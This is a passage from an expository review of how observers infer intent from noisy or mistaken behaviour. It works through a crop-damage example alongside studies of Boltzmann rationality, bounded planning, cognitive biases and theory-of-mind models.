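A hostile B that drives through daily would damage the crop 15 times before an observer with a beta of 0.1 suspected it. Raising beta to 0.5 saves 12 of those days and adds almost no risk of accusing a benign neighbour. Raising it from 1 to 2 saves only one day and makes a false accusation more than seven times as likely. The advice to err on the side of a low beta is therefore not a general rule for threats. It holds for small errors in beta when a day's damage is minor compared with the harm of a false accusation, but fails if the error is large or the damage can't be repaired.

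Raising beta is a poor way to protect the crop, though. If A can't risk another day's damage, A can keep the most accurate beta and act on a lower probability of hostility. With a beta of 1, one drive gives a 28% probability of hostility, which is plenty to justify a fence but far too low to justify revenge. An observer who assumes a beta of 4 gets 99% and would see no reason to treat the two responses differently.

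*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a defender misjudges how noisy an attacker's choices are. The defender places decoys in a computer network and must predict which machine the attacker will choose. One defence plan assumed a Boltzmann-rational attacker, and the other assumed an attacker who never errs. The study varied the assumed and true beta independently between 0.5 and 50. The plan that allowed for noise did better in all 144 comparisons, across two networks and two ways of scoring vulnerabilities. In one version of the game, its advantage was 0.03 to 0.49 points on losses of about 77.

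The advantage came mainly from ties. The plan for a flawless attacker left several machines equally attractive and assumed that the attacker would pick the one best for the defender, but a Boltzmann attacker splits its choices evenly among them. The plan that allowed for noise did slightly worse against an epsilon-greedy attacker, because it mostly goes for the single best target.

A noisy attacker can be more dangerous than a flawless one. On the smaller network, the defender's best possible result was −48.9 against a flawless attacker, −47.3 against one with a beta of 0.1, and −51.2 against one with a beta of 0.5. These results support allowing for error even in an enemy, but they don't test the risk of excusing an enemy, because the defender knows from the start that the attacker is hostile.

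### Inferring noise and goal together

A doesn't have to settle on one value of beta. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be a careless driver with a beta of 0.5 or a careful one with a beta of 4, whatever B's goal is. The prior probability of hostility is still 5%. There are now four possible kinds of neighbour, and A can apply Bayes' rule to all of them at once.

| Kind of neighbour | Prior | Chance of driving through | Prior × chance |
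|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, careless | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.1277 |
| Benign, careful | 47.5% | 0.03% | 0.0002 |
| Hostile, careless | 2.5% | 73.1% | 0.0183 |
| Hostile, careful | 2.5% | 99.97% | 0.0250 |

The last column adds up to 0.1712. The two hostile rows make up 25% of that total and the two careless rows 85%. After one drive, A should therefore think B is probably a benign neighbour who drives badly. To account for another drive, A multiplies each row by its chance of driving through again.

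| Drives through the crop | Hostile, if beta is fixed at 0.5 | Hostile, if beta is fixed at 4 | Hostile, if beta is unknown | Careless, if beta is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 99% | 25% | 85% |
| 2 | 28% | over 99.9% | 53% | 66% |
| 3 | 51% | over 99.9% | 79% | 43% |

The probability that B is careless rises at first and then falls. After one drive, carelessness is the most plausible explanation because most neighbours are benign. But a careless benign B would drive through twice in a row only 7% of the time, while a careful hostile B almost always would.

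If A is unsure about beta, A should average the accident rates rather than the beta values. A benign B of unknown carefulness has an accident about 13% of the time, which corresponds to a beta of roughly 0.93. Fixing beta at 2.25, the average of the two values, would give 83% after one drive instead of 25%. Even a beta of 0.93 would be wrong for the second drive, giving 68% instead of 53%, because it treats the two drives as independent, whereas if B is careless, the same carelessness explains both.

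The prior over beta also matters. If A had been 95% sure that B was a careful driver, the first drive would have raised the probability of hostility to 79%. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) examines this dependence for robots that predict human movement by calculating how quickly, at best, a robot can discover that its model of a person doesn't fit.

A hostile B could exploit an observer who learns beta by appearing careless first, so that later damage looks less hostile. If B drives through the crop one day and goes round it the next, the probability of hostility returns to 5%, as it does with a fixed beta, but A is now 99.8% sure that B is careless. Three more drives through the crop then raise the probability of hostility to only 51%, compared with 79% after three drives without the mixed record.

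### What the data cannot settle about beta

The example is easier than usual because A knows how much B stands to gain or lose. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that if neither the noise level nor the size of the rewards is known, behaviour reveals only the two combined. A careful player with little at stake acts exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. The same limit applies to learning from people's comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), nobody can identify beta without a calibration reward.

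Virk and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that they know the overall size of the rewards. In simulated games with a true beta of 0.5 and 10,000 observations, their method recovered the reward values with an average error of 0.12. A method that knew beta had an error of 0.14, while assuming a beta of 1 gave 0.50 and assuming 0.25 gave 1.04. Doubling beta halves the inferred rewards and halving it doubles them. Since the true rewards had a total size of 1, this change of scale alone would produce errors of 0.5 and 1, close to the last two figures. When the whole policy is known, a wrong beta leaves the order of the rewards intact, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the square of the mismatch.

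Assuming too much noise makes A too forgiving after one or two drives, but after many it can make A overestimate B's motive. Suppose A watches for a year, sees B drive through on 88% of days and tries to estimate how much B gains from the damage. A's estimate would be 2 with a beta of 1 but 4 with a beta of 0.5, because a more careless driver would need a stronger motive to be so consistent. If A wrongly used 0.5, A would be right that B is hostile but would exaggerate how badly B wants to do harm.

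A low estimate of beta can also mean the observer has the wrong list of goals. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) therefore treats beta as the robot's confidence in its model of a person. When someone walks in a way that their assumed goal doesn't explain, the estimate of beta falls, so the robot predicts a wider range of movements and plans more cautiously. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) updates such an estimate after each action, keeping it between a low and a high value.

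This is a good model for A because it lets A excuse B without trusting B. In the example with two possible betas, A thinks after the first drive that B is 75% likely to be benign. But the probability that B will drive through the crop again the next day has risen from 17% to 42%. Much of that risk comes from benign carelessness, and a fence would help whether or not B is benign.

### One noise level or many?

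People are more careful at some things than at others. Jeon and colleagues' general formula already has a separate beta for each type of feedback, and recent work also varies noise by person and situation. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) gives each demonstrator an unknown level of expertise and also scores how likely each action in each state is to be optimal, so the model can represent an expert who is weak in particular situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a simpler method for comparison, in which the researchers fix each demonstrator's beta in advance from that person's declared level of skill.

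Noise can also vary within one person's behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate rationality level for each feature of the reward. After the robot asks someone to pay attention to one feature, it assumes a high level for that feature and a low one for the rest. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the rationality level, beta, with the context when learning from people's choices between an AI model's outputs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that make fewer mistakes as they learn what is good for them, so early errors should count less than late ones.

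Suppose A has found that B drives with a beta of 4 by day and 0.5 at night. If B drives through the crop once, A should put the probability of hostility at 99% if it happened at noon and 13% if it happened at midnight. An observer who used one beta for both times would overestimate the probability of hostility at night or underestimate it by day.

But if A can choose a new beta for each trip after seeing how it ended, A can excuse any harm. Setting beta to zero whenever B flattens the crop makes the likelihood ratio for every harmful trip 1, so no amount of damage counts against B. To avoid this, A has to base the noise level on something other than the harm, such as darkness or an unfamiliar vehicle, and preferably measure that level in cases where B's goal is known.

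Even this may fail if the noise depends on how much attention B was paying. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the observer then can't separate the strength of a preference from the amount of attention paid. People who choose an option about half the time may like both options equally or may have hardly looked. If B drives through the crop every second day, it may not care about the crop or may never have looked at the fork, and watching it for another month under the same conditions wouldn't tell A which.

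## What if the mistake lies in the plan or keeps recurring?

Suppose B's vehicle has a blind spot on the left, where the track round A's crop branches off. B means no harm, but it never sees the turning, so it drives through the crop every morning. Or suppose B doesn't plan far enough ahead and takes a track that ends in the crop. In either case, a model that allows only for random slips at the wheel can't explain the damage well.

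### Five identical mistakes

Models of action noise usually treat mistakes as independent, which makes a run of identical mistakes look like intent. Suppose A thinks that 90% of neighbours are benign and can see the turning, 5% are benign but have the blind spot, and 5% are hostile. Neighbours in the first group slip into the crop on 5% of days, and those in the other two groups drive through it on 95% of days. The table compares A with an observer who doesn't know about blind spots and expects all benign neighbours to slip on 5% of days.

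| Drives through the crop | Hostile, if the observer ignores blind spots | Hostile, if A allows for them | Blind spot, if A allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 95% | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 50% | 50% |

After five drives, the observer who ignores blind spots puts the odds that B is hostile at about 130,000 to 1, while A puts them at even. They agree that B didn't just slip five times, since a benign driver with good sight would do that about three times in ten million. They disagree only because A also considers that B may have a blind spot.

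A's estimate also stops changing. A hostile neighbour and one with the blind spot are equally likely to drive through, so further drives leave their relative probability where the prior set it. If only 0.5% of neighbours had the blind spot, A's estimate of hostility would settle at 91% instead of 50%.

An observer might try to fix this by assuming more noise, but would then predict B's behavior poorly. If the observer assumes that everyone slips 40% of the time, five drives through the crop leave the probability of hostility at only 29%. But after seeing B damage the crop on all five mornings, the same observer would put the probability of damage the next morning at 46%. A, who allows for the blind spot, puts it at 95%.

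*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates the same problem with the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A model that treats errors as random will conclude that the person wants to smoke. It may predict very well when the person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

A blind spot can also be in the driver's attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who simplifies the scene before planning. The driver picks a set of objects to attend to and then takes the best route for a world that contains only those objects. The probability of picking a particular set is

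P(set of objects) ∝ exp(real value of the resulting route − number of objects + bias)

Each bias makes the driver more or less likely to notice a type of object, such as ice. The driver starts a trip with one set of biases and keeps it throughout, so all the mistakes on that trip can have the same cause. On one simulated street, a driver with a moderate bias toward ignoring ice drove over one patch but avoided another. A driver with a strong bias drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars.

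In this model, B's chance of overlooking the crop depends on how much B cares about it. Suppose B has no bias and drives through the crop whenever B overlooks it. A benign B that loses 2 from the damage overlooks the crop 27% of the time, but a devoted friend that loses 6 does so less than 1% of the time. So even if B really didn't see the crop, the oversight is some evidence that B wasn't very concerned about it.

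Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers, observed each on 125 trips through 25 scenes, and tried to recover their biases. They recovered a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that drivers tended to notice the cars whatever their bias was, so their driving gave the observer little evidence of it.

### An agent that plans only so far

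Assuming that slips are independent also causes problems within a single journey. Suppose the track into the crop has four stretches, and B could turn back before each one. If B slips 5% of the time, the probability of four independent slips in a row is about six in a million. But if B had one bad plan, B would drive all four stretches without slipping.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore put the mistakes into the planning. Their agent plans part of the way, acts, and plans again when it needs to. Alanqary and colleagues added confused goals and slips. The combined model works like this:

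1. The agent has a goal but can temporarily confuse it with a similar one. At each step there is a small chance that it switches to the confused version, or back again.
2. If the agent's current plan still covers the situation, the agent follows it without further thought. Otherwise it makes a new plan.
3. To plan, the agent draws a search budget, which is the largest number of situations it will examine. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters. After each situation the agent carries on with probability q, and it stops planning the r-th time it fails to carry on.
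4. The agent searches with a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that always examines the most promising situation next. The estimated total cost of a situation, f, is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess of the distance left to the goal. The noisy version picks each situation with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), so a higher γ makes the search more random. If the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last situation it examined, even if that is well short of the goal.
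5. The agent takes the next action in its plan, except for a fixed chance of a slip.

The formula in step 4 looks like Boltzmann noise, but the noise affects what the agent thinks about, not what it does. An agent that settles on a poor plan can still carry it out perfectly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated imperfect behaviour with r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 situations. Suppose B must examine ten situations to learn that the track into the crop is a dead end. The search then stops too early about 10% of the time, or about 30% of the time if q is 0.9 instead.

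Suppose that a benign B enters the track only if its search stops too early, a hostile B enters it 95% of the time, and A's prior probability that B is hostile is 5%. If q is 0.95, seeing B on the track raises that probability to 33%. A Boltzmann observer, however, assumes B already knows the track is a dead end. If getting stuck lowers a benign B's utility by 10 and beta is 1, this observer expects a benign B to enter the track about once in 22,000 trips, so seeing B there would make the observer 99.9% sure that B wanted to be in the crop.

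### Keeping a set of guesses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter to estimate the agent's goal, because exact inference would require adding up the probabilities of far too many possible plans. The observer starts with a limited number of guesses, called particles, each combining a goal with a plan. After each action, the observer runs the planner again to extend any plans that have run out, then gives more weight to the guesses that match what the agent did and less to the others. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by the guesses that include it.

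Over time, a few guesses can hold nearly all the weight. The observer then copies those guesses, drops the weak ones, and revises some of those that remain by trying another goal or by replanning from about the point where the guess and the behaviour diverged. A month of careful driving might eliminate every guess in which B is hostile, and without some way to bring them back, such as these revisions, A could never suspect B again.

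The method also takes less computation, because the observer never has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal. But it makes the observer more confident on little evidence, because a few actions can be enough to identify a plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this on a simulated computer network in which an agent carried out one of 20 possible sets of attacks. After a quarter of the actions, their method gave the true goal an average probability of 56% and ranked it first in 65% of cases. A Boltzmann observer gave the true goal only 9% but ranked it first in 94% of cases, though it had the unfair advantage of knowing beforehand which situations the agent would pass through. Even so, an observer deciding whether to accuse someone should consider how often its top-ranked goal is right, as well as the probability it gives that goal.

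### Locked gems and misspelt words

The main test of the planning model was a maze puzzle in which an agent tries to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent ignores the doors when it guesses the remaining distance, so it sometimes heads for a gem without the keys it needs.

In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The average human judgments correlated at 0.89 with the planning model and 0.51 with a Boltzmann observer. On one path, the agent went back for a key it had missed. People inferred that it wanted the gem behind the second door, but the Boltzmann observer kept giving a different gem a higher probability, because Boltzmann noise makes an agent fairly likely to undo an earlier step by mistake.

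The method also worked on behaviour its own planner had not produced. When five people played the agent in the gem puzzle, it ranked their true goal first in 79% of cases after three quarters of their actions.

Alanqary and colleagues then ran two larger experiments. In the first, they recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of 18, who watched 16 paths through the gem puzzle. The correlation between the full model and the average human judgment was 0.87.

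One path shows what the planning model adds. The agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door instead of collecting the other two keys, and then gets stuck at the second door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would never get there. The full model made the same inference. The Boltzmann observer, at that same point, assigned less probability to the red gem, which the agent could no longer reach, and more to the yellow one, which was now the only gem it could reach without a key.

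A's dead-end track has the same structure. An observer who assumes that agents foresee the consequences of their plans will conclude that they wanted whatever resulted, which in B's case is a flattened crop.

In their second experiment, Alanqary and colleagues analysed data from 27 of the 32 people they recruited. Participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Their judgments about the intended word had a correlation of 0.86 with the full model's predictions. When the agent had stacked "paer", "pear" was the most likely goal according to both the participants and the full model. Under the Boltzmann observer model, "reap" was more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

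Simpler models sometimes did as well as the full model or better. On gem paths where the agent took only a few false steps, the Boltzmann model and a version with slips but no planning limits matched people slightly better. With the blocks, some simpler models did slightly better on both slips and planning mistakes. The Boltzmann model did well even on the planning mistakes, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to correct them, so they looked like slips. A model of planning therefore helps most when a mistake lasts or can't be undone. If B's wheels cross one corner of the crop and come straight back, a plain slip rate is probably good enough.

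The correlations call for some caution because Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to fit the same judgments they used to compare the models. The full model usually stayed ahead when they checked other settings. But in the gem puzzle, the best beta for the Boltzmann model was 0.125, the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have done better.

The participants were much better at inferring the goal than at identifying the type of mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the last two sequences, people noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% of those with the blocks, and never reported a mistake where there was none. But they identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. A might therefore be right that B was trying to reach the gate and still not know whether B steered badly or planned badly. In all these puzzles, the agent's mistakes harmed only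 the agent, so the results don't show how people judge a mistake that harms them.

### Bad days and bad planners

The planning model explains how one bad plan can produce a series of bad actions, but it doesn't yet explain why the same bad plan would recur every morning, because the agent draws a new search budget each time it plans. Suppose again that a benign B's search stops too early 10% of the time. After B drives down the dead-end track once, A assigns a 33% probability to B being hostile. After five such drives on separate days, that probability rises to 99.98% if each day's budget is independent of the last.

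Suppose that 10% of benign neighbours always plan badly enough to take that track and the other 90% never do. The same share of benign drives ends in the crop as before, so A's estimate after one drive is unchanged. But after five drives, A puts the probability that B is hostile at only 29%. The result depends far more on whether B is having a series of bad days or is a bad planner than on the exact size of the budget. A real B would probably remember getting stuck on Monday, though, so five identical failures to plan are harder to believe than five failures to see the turning.

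*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives each agent or group of agents its own distribution of inference budgets, which the observer infers together with the goals. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze with two stars goes for the orange one when it is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the path to the orange one is harder to work out, even though that path isn't any longer. Boltzmann noise can't explain this change because it doesn't depend on how hard the value of an action is to calculate.

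Trying every possible budget takes little extra computation if the agent uses a search that it can stop at any point. To work out what an agent with a budget of 20 would do, the observer has to compute the answers for all the smaller budgets anyway.

In a simulated maze with five agents whose budgets ranged from 1 to 20, the method predicted 44% of the agents' moves and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. But Jacob and colleagues generated that behaviour with the same kind of planner their method assumes. The advantage nearly disappeared with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method scored 84.0% against 83.9% when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 82.7% against 83.5% when they grouped rounds by difficulty. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a rival model that varied another setting of the same search.

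The inferred budgets were still informative, since they were larger for stronger chess players and for games that allowed more time per move. Nearly all chess players want to win, so an observer can learn about their planning from their mistakes without doubting their goals. A could likewise watch how far ahead B plans when only B's own interests are involved.

### Choosing a route and driving it

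B may be a careful planner and a clumsy driver. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, allow for this with one noise level for the choice of strategy and another for how the agent carries it out. They apply the idea to robots that learn a household task from one to three demonstrations. Simplified, the two rules are

P(strategy | goal) ∝ exp(−β for strategy × robust cost of the strategy)

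P(movement | strategy) ∝ exp(−β for execution × cost of the movement)

The movement must also be a feasible way to carry out the strategy. The robust cost is low if there are many low-cost ways to do so, so a route that works only with perfect steering has a high robust cost.

The separation keeps A from excusing a bad choice of route because of bad driving. Suppose B's tracks weave from side to side but run through the crop from one end to the other. With the original stakes of 2 and a prior of 5%, an observer with a single beta might lower it to 0.5 because of the weaving, and would then put the probability of hostility at 13%. If A knows that B steers badly but chooses its routes with a beta of 2, the probability is 74%, because the weaving is a result of B's steering and reveals almost nothing about why B took that route.

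The robot compares the strategy it saw with others that would have achieved the same goal. A detour suggests that the demonstrator wanted something along the way only if a more direct route was available. There are too many possible intentions to list, so a vision-language model (an AI model that handles both images and text) generates candidates as short programs. A planner then scores each candidate by how sensible the demonstration would be if the demonstrator had that intention.

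In a two-dimensional test with three demonstrations of spatial tasks, the robot did the right thing in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% when the vision-language model judged its own proposals without the planner's scores. On a real robot arm with four long tasks, the method recovered the intended program for three of them from a single demonstration. After three demonstrations, its plans succeeded in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. These comparisons remove the planner's scores altogether, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from having two noise levels. The demonstrators were also trying to be understood, which a hostile B would not do.

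### Giving in at the fork

Some recurring mistakes come from temptation. Evans and colleagues model agents that discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward after a delay of d counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where a larger k means a more impatient agent. If k is 1 and d is in days, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money is worth only $55 to it. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the 30th day arrives, it changes its mind.

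The same thing could happen to B. Suppose driving through the crop saves B effort worth 1.5 at once but causes regret worth 2.5 a day later, when B sees the damage. The evening before, with a k of 1, the saving counts for 0.75 and the regret for 0.83, so B plans to go round. At the fork, the saving counts for the full 1.5 and the regret for 1.25, so B drives through, and it can do this every day despite regretting it each time.

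Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, which don't expect to change their minds, from sophisticated agents, which do and plan around it. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has the same preferences, takes a longer path to avoid the temptation. A sophisticated B might likewise take a longer road that never reaches the fork, and A could learn more about B's goodwill from that detour than from a trip past the crop.

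The observer in their model infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type together. From Alice's path, it concludes that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them. The same model allows for ignorance. Beth's longer path would also make sense if she wanted to eat at a noodle shop on the way and didn't know it was closed.

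Three experiments compared the model with people. In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it choose the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw one of the paths without this background and explained it in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. In the third, 50 people saw an agent go to the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of people thought it did. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, but they didn't just count visits, as a model with only random noise would.

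B's temptation doesn't fit neatly under either accident or intent. B knows about the crop when it turns the wheel, so the damage is hardly an accident. But B doesn't want the damage either, and would go round if that were a little easier. An observer who considers only hostility and slips will misread B.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even when the observer knows an agent discounts non-exponentially, the agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to work out what would be best for it.

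### When a known bias helps and a wrong one misleads

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that an agent that makes mistakes can often be easier to understand than a flawless one, if the observer knows how it errs. They simulated several biases by changing one part of the agent's planning at a time, such as its optimism or how far ahead it looks. In small random worlds, all but one of the types of bias they tried had at least one setting that made the agent's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

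In one of their tests, a car has to merge between two others. A driver who looks far ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swings off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally. The observer had to choose between four reward functions and could gain at most about 1.39 units of information. It gained 0.70 from drivers who looked three steps ahead and 0.004 from those who looked seven.

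Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann behaviour reveals everything, provided the observer knows the agent's whole policy. The field example helps explain why. Neighbours who lose 0.5, 2 or 6 from damage to the crop all go round every day if they never err, so A can't tell them apart. With a beta of 1, they drive through on 38%, 12% and 0.2% of days respectively. Given enough days, A can work out how much each neighbour cares about the crop from how often they drive through.

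Persistent habits can help in the same way. *GRAIL* (2026) covers agents that always favour one of several equally good routes. In its test maze, the habitual first steps had the same value for both of the agent's possible goals. A method that had learned the habit for each goal could still tell the goals apart, while a method based on values couldn't.

The benefit depends on having the right model of the mistakes. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann noise but the agent had a systematic bias, the observer's conclusions could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to the agent than the small one.

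An approximate model of the bias can still help. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But the researchers simulated all the agents and gave each a single bias. With a real neighbour, A would first have to find out which biases B has, and A may not be able to learn this from B's behaviour alone.

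If A does know that B has a blind spot on the left, A can allow for it when judging B's intent. When the turning is on the left, hostile and benign drivers with this blind spot both drive through the crop on 95% of days, so A can't learn anything about B's intent from the damage. When the turning is on the right, a benign B can see it and drives through by mistake only 5% of the time, so one drive through the crop makes the odds of hostility 19 times higher.

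If A only imagines the blind spot, A will excuse a hostile B by the same reasoning. Suppose A is sure that every benign neighbour has a blind spot on the left and only ever sees B pass a turning on that side. Even if B flattened the crop every day for a year, A's probability that B is hostile would still be 5%.

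## How do the models handle harm done out of false belief or ignorance?

Suppose B drives through A's field because B mistakenly believes that A has already brought in the harvest. An observer who assumes that B knows the crop is still standing has to explain the drive, wrongly, as a slip, a bad plan or malice. To explain it correctly, the observer has to assume that B plans according to B's own beliefs, and then infer those beliefs and B's goal together.

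### Planning on a belief

In an MDP, the agent always knows the state. To model an agent that doesn't, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent receives observations that reveal only part of the state, and it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses actions by their expected value under the belief.

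Suppose B starts the week thinking there is a 50% chance that A has harvested. B then sees a harvester leaving A's farm, which is nine times as likely if A has harvested, so B is now 90% sure that A has. At the original stakes, a benign B loses 2 by flattening the crop, but now expects to lose only a tenth of that, or 0.2, by driving through. A hostile B expects to gain only 0.2. If A knows all this, the likelihood ratio falls from exp(2β) to exp(0.2β). With β = 4, one drive through the crop then raises A's probability that B is hostile from 5% to 10%, instead of to 99%.

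A usually has to guess what B believed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, presented a framework for inferring beliefs and desires jointly. In a simple form, the observer calculates

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(belief | what the agent saw) × P(goal)

and then adds up the results over all beliefs to get the probability of each goal. The first term still needs a noise model. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, uses the Boltzmann rule, but calculates the cost of each action from the state the agent believes it is in.

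### Poison that looks like sugar

Someone pours white powder into a colleague's coffee, and the powder is poison. An observer thinks 5% of people in this position are hostile. A kind person pours with probability 0.9 if they believe the powder is sugar and 0.05 if they believe it is poison. For a hostile person, these probabilities are reversed. The observer uses the label on the jar to estimate what the person believed.

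| What the observer assumes | Chance that a kind person pours | Chance that a hostile person pours | Likelihood ratio | Probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label makes belief in sugar 90% likely | 81.5% | 13.5% | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| The label makes belief in sugar 10% likely | 13.5% | 81.5% | 6.0 | 24% |
| The person knows it is poison | 5% | 90% | 18 | 49% |

In the first row, the poisoning makes the person look kinder than before, because someone who wished the colleague harm and thought the jar held sugar would have had little reason to sweeten the coffee.

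The second row is less comfortable, because the label warned of poison and the person poured anyway. The observer's four possible explanations are:

| Explanation | Prior × chance of pouring | Probability after the pour |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, believed it was sugar | 0.0855 | 51% |
| Kind, believed it was poison | 0.0428 | 25% |
| Hostile, believed it was sugar | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| Hostile, believed it was poison | 0.0405 | 24% |

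Before the person pours the powder, the observer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the person believes it is sugar. After the pour, the observer raises that to 51%. Most people are kind, and kind people rarely pour what they believe is poison, so the act is evidence that the person misread the label.

What the person saw affects the answer much more here than the exact error rate does. Changing the label moves the probability of hostility from 0.9% to 24%, whereas halving the error rate from 0.05 to 0.025 raises it in the second row only from 24% to 28%. With an error rate of zero, meaning nobody ever poured against their own wishes, it would still be only 32%, because a kind person might have misread the label. At that error rate, an observer who assumed that the person knew about the poison would be certain of hostility.

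The calculation assumes that kind and hostile people are equally likely to be mistaken about the jar. That is doubtful, since a poisoner may well have filled the jar and chosen the label. If hostile people always know what is in the jar, while kind people still rely on the label and have a 90% chance of believing it holds sugar, a hostile person is slightly more likely to pour than a kind one (90% against 81.5%). The probability of hostility is then 5.5% instead of 0.9%, so an innocent-looking label is good evidence of an accident only if the person had no better source of information.

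### The truck behind the building

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people infer beliefs and desires together. In their example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, turns back and eats at the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although there was none that day.

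The student went out of his way to reach a truck that he then rejected. An observer who assumed that he knew where every truck was would have to treat the detour as noise.

The researchers' model multiplies the prior by three probabilities:

P(what he sees | situation) × P(new belief | what he sees, old belief) × P(action | new belief, desire)

The agent sees what is in its line of sight, and each step slightly reduces its utility. It chooses actions with Boltzmann noise, and the researchers fitted the noise parameter beta to participants' judgments.

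In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of 73 such scenarios. They rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had originally believed was in the hidden parking spot. In the second, 176 people knew which food carts the agent preferred but could not see the carts, and had to work out where they were from the agent's path. The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives the median correlation with average human judgments on scenarios not used to fit the model.

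| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent's beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row matters most for A. A model without false beliefs naturally can't predict what people say about beliefs, but it also did worse at predicting what they say about desires. An observer who assumes that B knows everything is therefore likely to misjudge B's goals as well.

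The movement-based model matched the full model on judgments about beliefs in the first experiment, which weakens the case that people must have been reasoning about minds when they made those judgments. But it needed separately fitted weights for each experiment, 10 in the first and 48 in the second, and it did much worse on everything else.

Small differences in the layout of the scene also changed people's judgments about beliefs, but hardly affected their judgments about desires. To judge B's beliefs, A would therefore need to know quite precisely where B was and what B could see from there.

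These results cover only agents whose behaviour was consistent with rational planning, because Baker and colleagues left out the five of their original 78 scenarios where it was not. Nobody in the scenarios was harmed, so the participants had no reason to look for someone to blame.

Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, asked people to steer a figure through mazes. Some participants saw the whole maze and one exit. Others saw four possible exits but could tell which was theirs only once it came into view, and a third condition made the path uncertain. A model that considered every combination of goals and beliefs quickly came to require too much computation. Switching between simpler models, each suited to one kind of uncertainty, took less computation and predicted people's moves better. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of model, proposing one for each question and then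 adjusting it.

Switching has a drawback for A, who moves to a more complex model only when the simple one stops working. If A starts by assuming that B knows about the crop, then "B is hostile" explains the daily damage well, and A never has a reason to consider that B might be mistaken.

### When the agent knows more than the observer

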